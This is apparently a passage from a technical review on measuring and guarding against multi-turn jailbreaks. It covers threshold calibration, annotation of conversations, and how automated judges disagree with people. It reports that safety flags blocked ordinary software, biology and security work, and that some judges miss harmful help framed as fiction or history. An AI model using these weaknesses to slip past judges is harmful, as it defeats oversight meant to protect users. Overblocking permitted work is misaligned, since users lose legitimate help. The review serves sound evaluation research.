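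Real attackers learn which methods fail and invent new ones. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 10 attack strategies and tested on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for instance with Meta's small Prompt Guard model. The change in attacks was fairly mild, since the same language model carried out the old and new strategies. A threshold calibrated on generated attacks would probably fall well short of its guarantee against human attackers, who did much better in the tests above.

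*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how much such a change can cost. The operator gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for examples that are less like current attacks. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee becomes:

probability of success ≥ γ − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the example's weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities would change if that example and the new one swapped places, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

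Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration conversations use an outdated attack with a distance of 1, and the other 79 match current attacks. With equal weights, the guarantee could fall from 95% to 75%. Giving the outdated conversations a weight of zero restores it to 95%, though the threshold is then based on only 79 examples. If all 99 are outdated, no choice of weights helps and the operator needs new attacks. Distances are also hard to estimate for an attack nobody has seen yet. Zhang and colleagues leave weighting to future work.

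The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, and a persistent attacker can simply open another.

### When the turn labels are wrong

Labeling errors can make the threshold too strict or too loose. Suppose the fourth reply is the first unsafe one. If the label marks the second instead, calibration requires stopping earlier than necessary, which protects users but causes more false refusals. If the label marks the sixth, a stop that lets the user see five replies counts as timely, although the fourth was already unsafe. Enough late labels would break the guarantee, and the calibration results would not show it.

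Random labeling errors are usually less harmful. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator, about 5% of which were wrong. The method predicts a set of possible labels for each image. The sets were meant to include the correct label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time, because the errors made the sets larger. But the sets included the correct label less often than intended when the errors replaced rare labels with common ones. Annotators make this kind of error when they overlook a rare unsafe reply in a mostly harmless conversation.

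An operator who can put an upper limit on the label errors can raise the target to compensate. If late labels affect at most 3% of conversations, a target of stopping 98% in time by the recorded labels ensures at least 95% by the true ones. With 99 calibration conversations, the threshold would then have to stop 98 of them in time. Einbinder and colleagues give a similar correction, but their printed formula adds the noise to the permitted error rate, which would loosen the threshold. The noise has to be subtracted instead.

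In Conf-Guard's tests, language models wrote the labels, and human checkers agreed with 95.5% of the turn labels in a sample. Some labels may still mark a jailbreak too early. In the paper's example conversation, the first reply labelled as a jailbreak describes old tricks from sport, such as fans launching fireworks outside the visiting team's hotel. Stopping there counts as a success for Conf-Guard, but many operators would call it a false alarm.

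### Stopping compared with milder responses

Ending the conversation is the most disruptive response to an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could also trigger a stronger classifier or human review. These alternatives differ in whether they stop the unsafe reply from reaching the user.

| Response | Does an unsafe reply reach the user? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | Yes | Reviewers' time and some loss of privacy |
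| Show a warning with the reply | Yes | A brief interruption |
| Hold the reply for human review | Only if the reviewer makes a mistake | A delay |
| Switch to a weaker model | Only if the weaker model also gives unsafe help | A worse answer |
| Withhold one reply | No, but the attacker can try again | A lost answer |
| End the conversation | No | A lost conversation |

Conf-Guard's guarantee assumes the service withholds the reply. If the service only logs or warns, 95% of attacks may still trigger an alarm in time, but the user gets the harmful reply.

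Milder responses matter because most alarms are false when attacks are rare. At a false refusal rate of 5%, a million harmless conversations would produce 50,000 false alarms. Reviewing them by hand at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and few users would wait for the result in the middle of a chat. An operator could instead use a sensitive threshold for calling a second classifier and a much stricter threshold for ending the conversation.

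Companies already adjust their response to the level of risk. In its voice system GPT-Live, OpenAI can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources in text. It ends the conversation only in higher-risk cases.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 users can turn off the automatic switch to a less capable model. A flag then pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit their message and try again. Editing helps when the user's wording caused the flag, but it helps less when a file or search result did. It also gives attackers a chance to learn what gets through. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, which makes this probing more expensive. It says it charges for them only in the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

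Hiding an intervention gives attackers less information, but honest users can't tell they got a worse answer. Anthropic at first planned to downgrade some AI research requests on Fable 5 without telling the user. After researchers objected, it made the downgrades visible, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Even a block that stops only one reply can be a serious nuisance when it recurs. SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7 complained of flags on ordinary software development, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching material, with more than 30 such reports on one public forum in April 2026. The number of complaints doesn't give a false-positive rate, but errors in these subjects would be likely to repeat from turn to turn.

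## How people label multi-turn conversations

A threshold for stopping conversations can be only as reliable as the labels it is based on. People write many of these labels and check others, and the label they choose depends heavily on the question they are asked.

### One conversation, several correct labels

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she manages a clothes shop and asks how shops protect their stock. The chatbot describes tags, cameras and staff training. She asks where thieves most often succeed, and it replies that busy fitting rooms are a common weak point. She then admits that she has no shop and asks how to take a jacket without getting caught, and the chatbot refuses.

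The table shows how an annotator could correctly label this conversation under different instructions.

| Question for the annotator | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Did the user try to get forbidden help? | Yes |
| Did the chatbot give forbidden help? | Probably not |
| Does the final reply break the policy? | No |
| Does anything in the conversation break the policy? | Yes, the final request |
| Which category applies? | Illicit (OpenAI) or non-violent crimes (Llama Guard) |
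| How severe is it, from 1 to 5? | Perhaps 2 |
| Do you personally find the conversation unsafe? | Yes or no |

An attempt label is positive if the user tried to get forbidden help, as this user did. A success label is positive if the chatbot gave that help. Here it is probably negative, unless the remark about fitting rooms counts as advice on how to steal. An operator deciding whether to suspend a user needs attempt labels, while one measuring how often its chatbot gives forbidden help needs success labels. Hu and colleagues use each source dataset's definition, so a refused attempt could be positive in one part of their data and negative in another.

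To label an attempt, an annotator has to guess the user's intent. An annotator who has read the user's confession will probably see her question about thieves as preparation, but someone who had read only the first two messages would have little reason to. This makes it harder to say when an attempt began than whether there was one.

### One reply or the whole conversation

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of 350 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters could read the whole conversation, but the screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply as the part to assess. In the shop conversation that reply is a refusal, so a rater who assessed only that reply would call it safe. However, the paper describes most of the questions as being about the conversation, so some raters may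 have counted earlier replies too. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave raters of spoken dialogues clearer instructions, telling them to consider every turn and not only the last.

A label for a whole conversation can be badly wrong for one of its parts. This problem affects even Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA safety dataset whose items are only single prompts or prompts with one reply. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators gave each exchange a single label to keep the work manageable. A harmful request followed by a refusal could therefore count as unsafe.

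The team trained a guard model on data that applied these labels to the replies as well, and it detected harmful replies with an F1 of 0.51 on one test and 0.52 on another. A comparable model trained with separate reply labels scored 0.77 and 0.85. Three language models produced those separate labels by voting on the replies in unsafe exchanges, so the reply labels in Aegis 2.0 are partly machine-generated.

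### Categories, severity and doubt

Aegis 2.0 lets annotators choose from 12 categories of harm, such as violence or criminal planning. They can also choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware and fraud.

Annotators can choose "Needs Caution" if they can't tell whether a text is safe. This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people labelled, or 13%. The team counted these items as safe when training its models, so 52% of the items were counted as unsafe. Counting the "Needs Caution" items as unsafe would have raised that share to 65%. The team suggests that an operator could decide how to count them based on the product, since dark humour is more acceptable in a gaming chatbot than in one for business users.

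The label also combines two kinds of doubt. Under the instructions, annotators use it both when a text lacks context and when they are unsure whether it is toxic. Seeing more of the conversation might supply the missing context, but it wouldn't help an annotator who has all the context and is unsure whether the text counts as toxic under the policy.

Severity scores record smaller differences than a yes/no label does. For *TRACE*, two people gave multi-turn conversations a jailbreak score from 1 to 5 and chose whether the chatbot should allow, caution or decline. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was at least 0.89 on the scores and 0.92 on the action. A one-point difference in score counts a sixteenth as much as the difference between 1 and 5. But a score of 3 can mean "caution" and a score of 4 "decline", so a one-point difference can decide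 whether the user gets an answer.

### A fixed policy or personal judgement

Annotators can apply a written policy or give their own opinion. To test how much this matters, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave three groups of 20 people the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not (*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, 2021). The table gives the average agreement between members of each group and a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

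| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not make labels more consistent than asking for personal views did. A definition as brief as OpenAI's two sentences on illicit content may therefore not produce consistent labels either. People may disagree less about shoplifting advice than about hate speech, but they also have more to interpret in a conversation than in a single post.

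Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its rules needs annotators who apply those rules, while a researcher studying what the public finds acceptable needs the annotators' own opinions. Leaving the choice open is a mistake. The Aegis 2.0 instructions tell annotators to follow the categories but also to consider whether a text makes them uncomfortable, so a label could reflect either the policy or the annotator's reaction.

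### How often people agree

In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) describe a classifier for Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Three workers from a pool of 95 crowd workers labeled each of 11,997 online comments as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on only 52.9% of the comments, despite extensive instructions. For individual categories, full agreement ranged from 67.3% for toxic language to 95.5% for self-harm.

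The 95.5% agreement is limited evidence of consistent labeling because very few of the comments concern self-harm. If each worker had marked a random 1.5% of the comments as self-harm, all three would have agreed on about 96% of all comments. If each had flagged a random fifth of the comments as unsafe, all three would have agreed on 52%.

The annotators of Aegis 2.0 agreed about 74% of the time. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests that include images, two people labeled each request or reply "allow", "warn", "review" or "refuse". They chose the same label in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between "warn" and "review". In the rest, at least one of them chose "allow" or "refuse".

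There is less evidence on multi-turn conversations, but some of it is encouraging. Subramanian and colleagues had two people read 182 multi-turn conversations that an automated process had labelled unsafe. The two annotators agreed in 165 cases on whether the outcome was at least partly unsafe, which implies a kappa of about 0.78. In 48 of those cases, both rejected the automated label. As in *TRACE*, there were only two annotators, and a third might have set a different threshold for what counts as unsafe.

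Indirect requests seem harder to label. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people apply the MLCommons policy to replies from nine sources, mostly jailbreaks. All three agreed on 87.7% of the replies on average, but on only 64% when the attack used indirect clues instead of an open request. Multi-turn jailbreaks often hide their purpose too, so they may cause similar disagreement. Replies may also be harder to label than requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators matched the dataset's machine-made labels for 88.1% of the original requests but only 72.6% of the replies.

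### What a majority vote hides

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which can hide how much the raters disagreed. In DICES, 104 people rated every conversation, and about 60% of the individual ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and the rest call it safe, it gets the same majority label as one that nobody calls unsafe.

The problem is worse with the three to five raters that Aroyo and colleagues say most projects use. Suppose 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of three people chosen at random would call it unsafe about 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). The label would depend on who was on the panel, and nobody using the dataset could tell.

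A vote also may not show why raters chose a label. DICES raters answered 16 questions on topics such as dangerous content, political opinions and product endorsements, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall rating unsafe. Two raters could therefore both rate a reply unsafe, one because they thought it was dangerous and the other because they thought it endorsed a product.

Safety experts at Google labelled the same conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. The crowd raters may have missed violations that the experts recognised, but the experts also write the guidelines for such ratings and may apply a stricter standard than the public would. Part of the gap could also come from the voting rule, since the crowd's label could be "safe"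 when nearly half the raters said "unsafe".

### Mistakes and real differences

An annotator who labels the shop conversation as harmless because she skipped the last message would probably correct the mistake on a second reading. But rereading won't help if two annotators have both read the remark about fitting rooms and disagree over whether it is advice on stealing. Someone then has to add a rule to the policy or accept the disagreement.

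When annotators follow a fixed policy, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. When annotators give personal opinions, disagreement might be a sincere difference or an error, and the labels alone don't show which. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Removing careless raters makes sense, but someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations acceptable would look just like a rater who wasn't paying attention. The team acknowledges that separating sincere differences from noise needs more work.

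Projects that apply a fixed policy can correct their annotators as well as count their votes. The leaders of the Aegis 2.0 project rechecked at least 15% of the items and sent annotators corrections with explanations. Between batches, annotators had at least one full workday to correct their own labels without looking at anyone else's. This process should remove many careless errors, but it also teaches annotators who sincerely disagree to adopt the leaders' reading of the policy. That is useful for a policy classifier, though it would spoil the data in a survey of opinion.

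Another approach is to have people review disputed cases again. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) did this for items with large discrepancies, and *Guarding with Judgment* sent all 4,032 disagreements to adjudication. *Guarding with Judgment* also adjudicated 932 cases in which both people agreed but a model had given a different label, which could reveal mistakes that both people had made.

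Some developers leave out disputed items. Foo and Khoo trained their safe/unsafe classifier on labels from three language models and used only the 72% of texts on which all three agreed. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes many of the examples that would help a classifier learn the boundary between safe and unsafe texts.

### Who decides when a label looks wrong

In CourtGuard, one language model argues that a reply breaks a policy, another defends the reply, and a third gives the verdict. Suleymanov and colleagues ran it on 1,785 items from eight test sets and examined cases in which its verdict contradicted the existing label. They changed a label only if three human auditors all accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed the labels of 14.7% of the items from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers (about 22 labels), and 14.4% of those from ToxicChat (about 39).

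Some of the original labels that the audit changed were plainly wrong. A description of foxglove that warned the plant was toxic counted as unsafe, and a bomb threat that a chatbot had written on request counted as safe. Other changes are debatable. One user asked for detailed instructions for finding "chop shops", where thieves take stolen cars apart, and the chatbot suggested asking the police, junkyards and towing companies. The audit changed the label from safe to unsafe on the grounds that the reply helped with theft, but many people would keep the original label.

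The audit in *CourtGuard* removed more unsafe labels than it added, with the published total falling from 817 to 799. The paper's main text, however, emphasises violations that human labellers had missed.

According to an appendix, a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong, because the datasets define harm differently and label different things. For example, several ToxicChat items have no reply from the chatbot. If such an item is relabeled "safe" because an empty reply can't break any policy, the original label "toxic" can still be right for the prompt.

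The audit also favoured CourtGuard. The auditors checked only cases in which its verdict differed from the label, so every change turned one of its apparent errors into a correct answer. Any mistakes it shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The accuracy of one CourtGuard version rose from 85.5% to 90.7%, while Llama Guard 4's rose from 75.5% to 78.4%. The auditors also judged CourtGuard's arguments, which may have persuaded them. A fairer audit would have had people relabel a random sample without seeing the old label or CourtGuard's verdict.

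If a label is meant to record whether a text breaks a written policy, the policy's owner should have the final say, and auditors should apply the same policy. Suleymanov and colleagues instead applied MLCommons and OpenAI rules to datasets that other teams had built on different definitions, and HaloGuard's developers similarly judged public test sets by their own constitution. An operator can reasonably relabel a dataset to fit its own rules, but this creates a new test set whose scores aren't comparable with those on the old one. Other labels are meant to record what users find acceptable. Experts and models can't overrule users on that, and the share of people who object is more useful than a single verdict.

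## Why automated and human judgements differ

An automated judge and a human annotator can disagree over a borderline reply, just as two people can. But the judge's errors can also be mostly in one direction, which makes a chat model look safer or more dangerous than it is. This bias may come from the question the judge is given, the classes it has to choose from, the part of the conversation it assesses or the style of the reply.

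### Harmful text and successful help

OpenAI describes each of its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text contains content from the category. A success label instead records whether the reply fulfilled the request. If someone asks how to launder money and gets a page of abuse, the reply is harmful but doesn't help them. A clear explanation written like an accounting textbook would be a successful jailbreak, though little in its wording sounds dangerous. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) also distinguishes harmful content from fulfilling a request. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) compared several ways of grading the same replies to single prompts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint counted 5.7% of them as successful jailbreaks, while people counted 24.8%.

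A content score can also overcount successes, because the classifier may flag a refusal that discusses harm. Suppose 1,000 attacks lead to 50 successes and 950 refusals. A classifier that catches every success and flags 5% of the refusals would count about 98 successes, nearly twice the true number. The problem is worst for the safest chat models, since they produce the most refusals and the fewest successes.

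*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading chat models by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave annotators rules for deciding whether a jailbreak had succeeded. A reply that opens with an apology still counts as a jailbreak if it goes on to give specific, usable help, while one that opens with "Sure" but never gives the help does not. A reply with instructions for a different harmful task from the one the attacker wanted doesn't count either. A moderation classifier should still flag those instructions, so its output can be correct under its policy but differ from the annotators' label for whether the jailbreak succeeded.

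Judges built to measure jailbreak success also define it differently. Mu compared six of them on two sets of replies that people had labelled. Five of the six rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five, so differences among them come mainly from their instructions and scoring. JailbreakBench gives one overall verdict. StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each.

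JADES came closest to the human labels on both sets. One of the sets has 330 replies with no outright refusals, 73 of which people had labelled successful. JADES agreed with people on 95.2% of these replies. JailbreakBench agreed on 85.5%, not far above the 77.9% that a judge would score by calling every reply a failure. JailbreakBench's precision was only 64.7%. Its published scores imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and counted 30 failures as successes.

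Those errors partly cancel out in the attack success rate. JailbreakBench counted 85 successes (25.8%), while people counted 73 (22.1%). The two rates differ by less than four percentage points even though 48 verdicts were wrong, and the errors might not cancel out on replies from another chat model.

### Eight judges on the same replies

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, kept the replies and grading instructions fixed and changed only the judge. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine published types of jailbreak to make 900 prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B each answered all 900. Two more sets of replies, one with new requests and one with another chat model, brought the total to 3,600. Every prompt was single-turn, so the results are only indirect evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks.

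The judges sorted replies into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. A compliant reply gives the requested harmful information in a specific, usable form. An evasive reply doesn't refuse but gives no usable harmful detail. Eight main judges graded the first two sets, and six of them also graded the other two. The table shows the share of replies that each judge called compliant and the share it did not call a refusal. The last row gives estimates based on human labels for a sample.

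| Judge | Compliant, first set | Compliant, second set | Not refused, first set | Not refused, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
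| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |
| People (estimate) | 27.1% | 28.2% | – | – |

On identical text, the compliance rate in the first set ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. A developer who used only Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that the jailbreaks almost never worked. The judges' counts of refusals differed much less, in proportion.

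The three smallest judges cause most of the spread in compliance rates. Without them, the highest rate in each of the four sets was between 1.7 and 2.8 times the lowest. Their errors were mainly failures to identify compliant replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, labelled 152 replies in the first set compliant. Of these, Gemma 2 9B labelled 14 compliant and 137 evasive, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled 8 compliant, 118 evasive and 26 refusals. Gemma and Llama each labelled only one reply compliant that the reference judge had not.

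Random variation doesn't explain the difference. The reference judge graded each reply three times, and its votes differed on 12.1% of the first set. But the compliance rate it measured stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Model size isn't a full explanation either, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than gpt-oss-120b, which is more than five times as large.

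### Help inside a story

A story about a shoplifter gives the user shoplifting advice if the character explains the method in enough detail. The small judges in Bin Safi's study usually missed such help. The table shows how many of the replies in the first set that the reference judge called compliant were also called compliant by four other judges.

| Framing of the request | Reference judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b |
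|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 26 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Past events | 45 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 45 |

The grading instructions probably contributed to the difference. They define evasion partly as deflecting into fiction, roleplay or a general educational overview, although they also require the judge to assess a reply's substance and ignore its form. Bin Safi suggests that small judges, which had to answer with one word, matched the reply's style to that definition. In the second set, requests framed as questions about the past produced 63 of the 128 compliant replies, and Llama 3.1 8B identified none of those 63 as compliant.

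This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by changing the instructions, and it doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B also missed all 10 compliant replies to a type of attack that uses neither fiction nor history. The study also didn't test judges that choose between only two classes or classifiers trained for the task, so its results may not apply to them.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreak defences, found similar mistakes. Automated judges relied on phrases such as "sure" and "here is a tutorial", or misclassified harmful content in a fictional setting such as a film. A judge that combined several assessments came within 0.34 percentage points of the jailbreak success rate measured by humans, compared with 11.66 points for one that answered only yes or no. However, the combined judge used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard and took 47 times as long.

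### High agreement without a single success

Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance class, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the second set, with a kappa of 0.45. Agreement was this high because most of the replies were refusals, which it could recognise. The figures alone would suggest a mediocre but usable judge.

The failure is obvious once the four classes become two, compliant and not compliant. The reference judge found 128 compliant replies in 900 and Llama 3.1 8B found none. They therefore agreed on the other 772, which is 85.8%, but their kappa is zero:

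- Llama 3.1 8B called 100% of the replies not compliant, and the reference judge called 85.8% not compliant.
- Expected agreement is 1 × 0.858 + 0 × 0.142 = 0.858.
- Kappa is (0.858 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.

Merging the classes raised agreement from 78.0% to 85.8% but lowered kappa from 0.45 to zero. The four-class kappa didn't reveal the failure because it also reflects the ability to tell refusals from evasions, which doesn't help in counting successful jailbreaks.

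### Answers that fall between classes

If a user asks how to steal credit card data and the chat model explains how to protect it, the model hasn't refused, but the user hasn't got what they wanted. Bin Safi ruled that such replies were evasions, which raised the share of replies in the first set that Claude Opus 5 graded as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. With two other corrections made after the first round of grading, that share rose from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a much higher attack success rate for the same replies.

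The human annotators had more classes to choose from: the model gave the help, gave part of it, sidestepped the request, refused, wrote nonsense or left the reply blank. Of 39 replies in the first set that the reference judge had called evasive, the main annotator said that 16 sidestepped the request, 13 gave the help, 7 were nonsense and 3 gave part of it. How often the judge and the annotator agreed on these replies depends on how sidestepping is classed. They agreed on 48.7% if sidestepping and partial help both count as evasion, but on 7.7% if sidestepping counts as refusal instead.

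The 13 replies that gave the help explain why people found more compliance than the reference judge. Bin Safi weighted the sample that annotators labelled to represent the full set. With this weighting, the 13 replies add about 11 percentage points to the human estimate of 27.1%, which is roughly the whole gap between that estimate and the reference judge's 16.5% on the same sample.

Some of that gap arises because the human annotators and automated judges were given different questions. The annotators were asked whether the model gave the person what they asked for, even if the answer was brief or common knowledge. The judges were asked whether the information was specific and usable. A short, familiar answer could therefore meet the annotators' criterion but not the judges', even when both criteria were applied correctly.

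The human estimate for the second set, 28.2%, is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 18.8% to 40.8%. The sample included only 17 usable replies that the reference judge had labelled refusals, and each represented about 36 replies in the full set. Changing one label would move the estimate by about four percentage points. The published figures imply that the annotator thought at least two of these 17 replies gave the requested help, so two replies account for about 8 of the 28.2 points. The estimates support the conclusion that the small judges missed most successes, but they are too imprecise to show which of the better judges is closest to human judgement.

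Partial answers cause a similar problem in studies with three classes. One dataset Mu used labels jailbreaks as failed, partly successful or fully successful, but Mu counted partial successes as successes in the main comparison. JADES can use either two or three classes, depending on its thresholds. If a request has four equally important parts and the reply answers two of them well, the reply scores 0.5, which counts as a success with two classes and a partial success with three.

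In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), annotators checked a GPT-5 judge that had graded conversations as no, partial or full compliance. The judge was considerably more accurate after the researchers merged partial and full compliance. Merging the two grades cannot lower accuracy, because confusing one with the other no longer counts as an error. The annotators also saw the judge's grades and said whether they agreed, so they may have accepted some that they would not have given themselves.

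### What happens with several turns

Judging a multi-turn jailbreak also requires a rule for which replies to assess. In the earlier shop conversation, an automated judge that labels only the last reply should record a failed jailbreak, while a person who considers every reply may count the remark about fitting rooms as help.

In a 2024 study by the data company Scale AI, GPT-4o rated as successful between 88% and 94% of the multi-turn jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed. These figures do not show how many failed attempts it would also have rated as successful.

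*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) found even closer agreement between an automated judge and human experts. Three experts labelled 100 multi-turn conversations and agreed unanimously on 91. The judge, built from Llama 3.3 70B, matched the experts' majority label in 98 conversations, including all 91 unanimous ones. It received the whole conversation as context but labelled only the final reply, and the experts followed the same rule.

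This shows that a judge can match people closely when both answer the same question about the same reply. It doesn't test whether the judge can recognise harm spread over several replies, and Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues acknowledge that their method may undercount such attacks. They also don't report what share of the 100 conversations people labelled as successful. If it was 90%, a judge that labelled every conversation successful would have matched people's labels 90% of the time.

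*MultiBreak* (2026), a newer collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, found much less consistent results. The researchers ran the same jailbreaks on five chat models, used Llama Guard and a GPT model as judges, and compared both judges' verdicts with human labels on a sample.

| Chat model | Success rate, Llama Guard | Success rate, GPT judge | Llama Guard's agreement with people | GPT judge's agreement with people |
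|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 92.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 77.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 91.3% |

The models' ranking depends on the judge. DeepSeek's model is the most vulnerable of the five according to Llama Guard and the least vulnerable according to the GPT judge. A fixed adjustment couldn't reconcile the two judges' rates, because the GPT judge's rate is lower for three models and higher for two.

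On DeepSeek's model, the two judges also gave opposite rankings of the attacks. Llama Guard rated 29.3% of an older set of human-written jailbreaks as successful, compared with 12.7% of the *CoSafe* attacks. The GPT judge's figures were 4.8% and 23.5%.

The published rates are consistent with a human-labelled sample of 149 conversations per chat model, so the error counts can be worked out from them. For DeepSeek's model, people counted 134 successes, of which the GPT judge found 5 and Llama Guard found 109. Llama Guard also flagged 9 of the 15 failures, a false-positive rate of 60%, though this estimate is rough because the sample is so small. A judge that called every conversation a success would have agreed with people 90% of the time, more often than Llama Guard did.

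The success rate for DeepSeek's model was similar in the sample and the full collection when judged by Llama Guard (79% and 83%), but it differed when judged by GPT (3% and 27%). One possible reason is that the GPT judge changed, since the paper names GPT-4o mini for the main results and GPT-4.1 mini for the comparison with people. The very low agreement may therefore not apply to the judge used for the published success rates.

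Newer judges also disagreed. Qwen3Guard counted 73.5% of the *MultiBreak* conversations with DeepSeek's model as successful jailbreaks, while gpt-oss-safeguard counted 43.9%. Qwen3Guard's agreement with the GPT judge was 91% for financial crime but 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice. A policy that lacks a category for such advice could cause a gap like this even if both judges identified the content correctly.

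### When the human label changes

Some apparent errors by automated judges are errors in the human labels. Timm and colleagues compared automated verdicts with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. Three automated graders scored each reply for compliance with the request, relevance to the attacker's goal and the share of expected harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores reached their thresholds.

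The automated verdict initially differed from the human label for 84 replies. Reviewers then labelled these replies again without seeing the first label or the automated verdict. They changed the label for 18 of them, about one in five. Agreement rose from 86.0% to 89.0%, and the share of true jailbreaks that the automated graders missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. The final false-positive rate was 2.3%.

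Hiding the earlier verdicts kept the reviewers from simply siding with the automated graders. But the team rechecked only the disagreements, and this choice favoured the graders, as in the *CourtGuard* audit.

The remaining errors were mostly missed jailbreaks, as expected when a reply must pass all three tests to count as a successful jailbreak. The graders missed 33.3% of the successful jailbreaks about biology and 11.4% of those about cybersecurity, so a chat model's measured safety could depend on the mix of subjects tested.

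### Correcting an automated rate

A simple first check is to publish how many replies the judge put in each class. For Llama 3.1 8B on Bin Safi's second set, the counts were 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliant replies. Anyone reading these counts would know to inspect some of the evasions, which they couldn't tell from an accuracy figure alone.

When several judges have graded the same replies, Bin Safi proposes comparing their counts. The rule first excludes judges that do no better than always choosing the reference judge's most common class. If the second-highest count for a class is at least 10% of the replies, any judge with a third of that count or less gets a warning. In the second set, the second-highest compliance count among the main judges was 164, so the limit was about 55. The rule flagged the three smallest judges, which had counts of 51, 8 and 0, but not Llama 3.3 70B,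 which had 67. The rule needs at least two judges that can recognise compliance, and it would not detect a weakness that every judge shared.

Class counts can reveal a broken judge, but estimating the true success rate requires human labels on a random sample that includes replies the judge did not flag. Checking only the flagged replies gives the judge's precision but leaves out every successful jailbreak it missed.

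Suppose a judge flags 10% of jailbreak attempts as successful. In a random sample labelled by people, it detects 60% of true successes and has a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly passes 98% of failures. Its false-positive rate is therefore 2%. The corrected success rate is:

(flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 13.8%

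Of 1,000 attempts, about 138 would succeed and 862 would fail. The judge would flag 83 of the successes and 17 of the failures, which adds up to the 100 reported flags.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that researchers report a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled replies and correct the attack success rate for precision. In this example, the judge's precision is 83%, so correcting for precision alone would lower the rate from 10% to 8.3%, further from the true 13.8%. Dividing 8.3% by the judge's recall of 60% accounts for the successes the judge missed and gives 13.8%.

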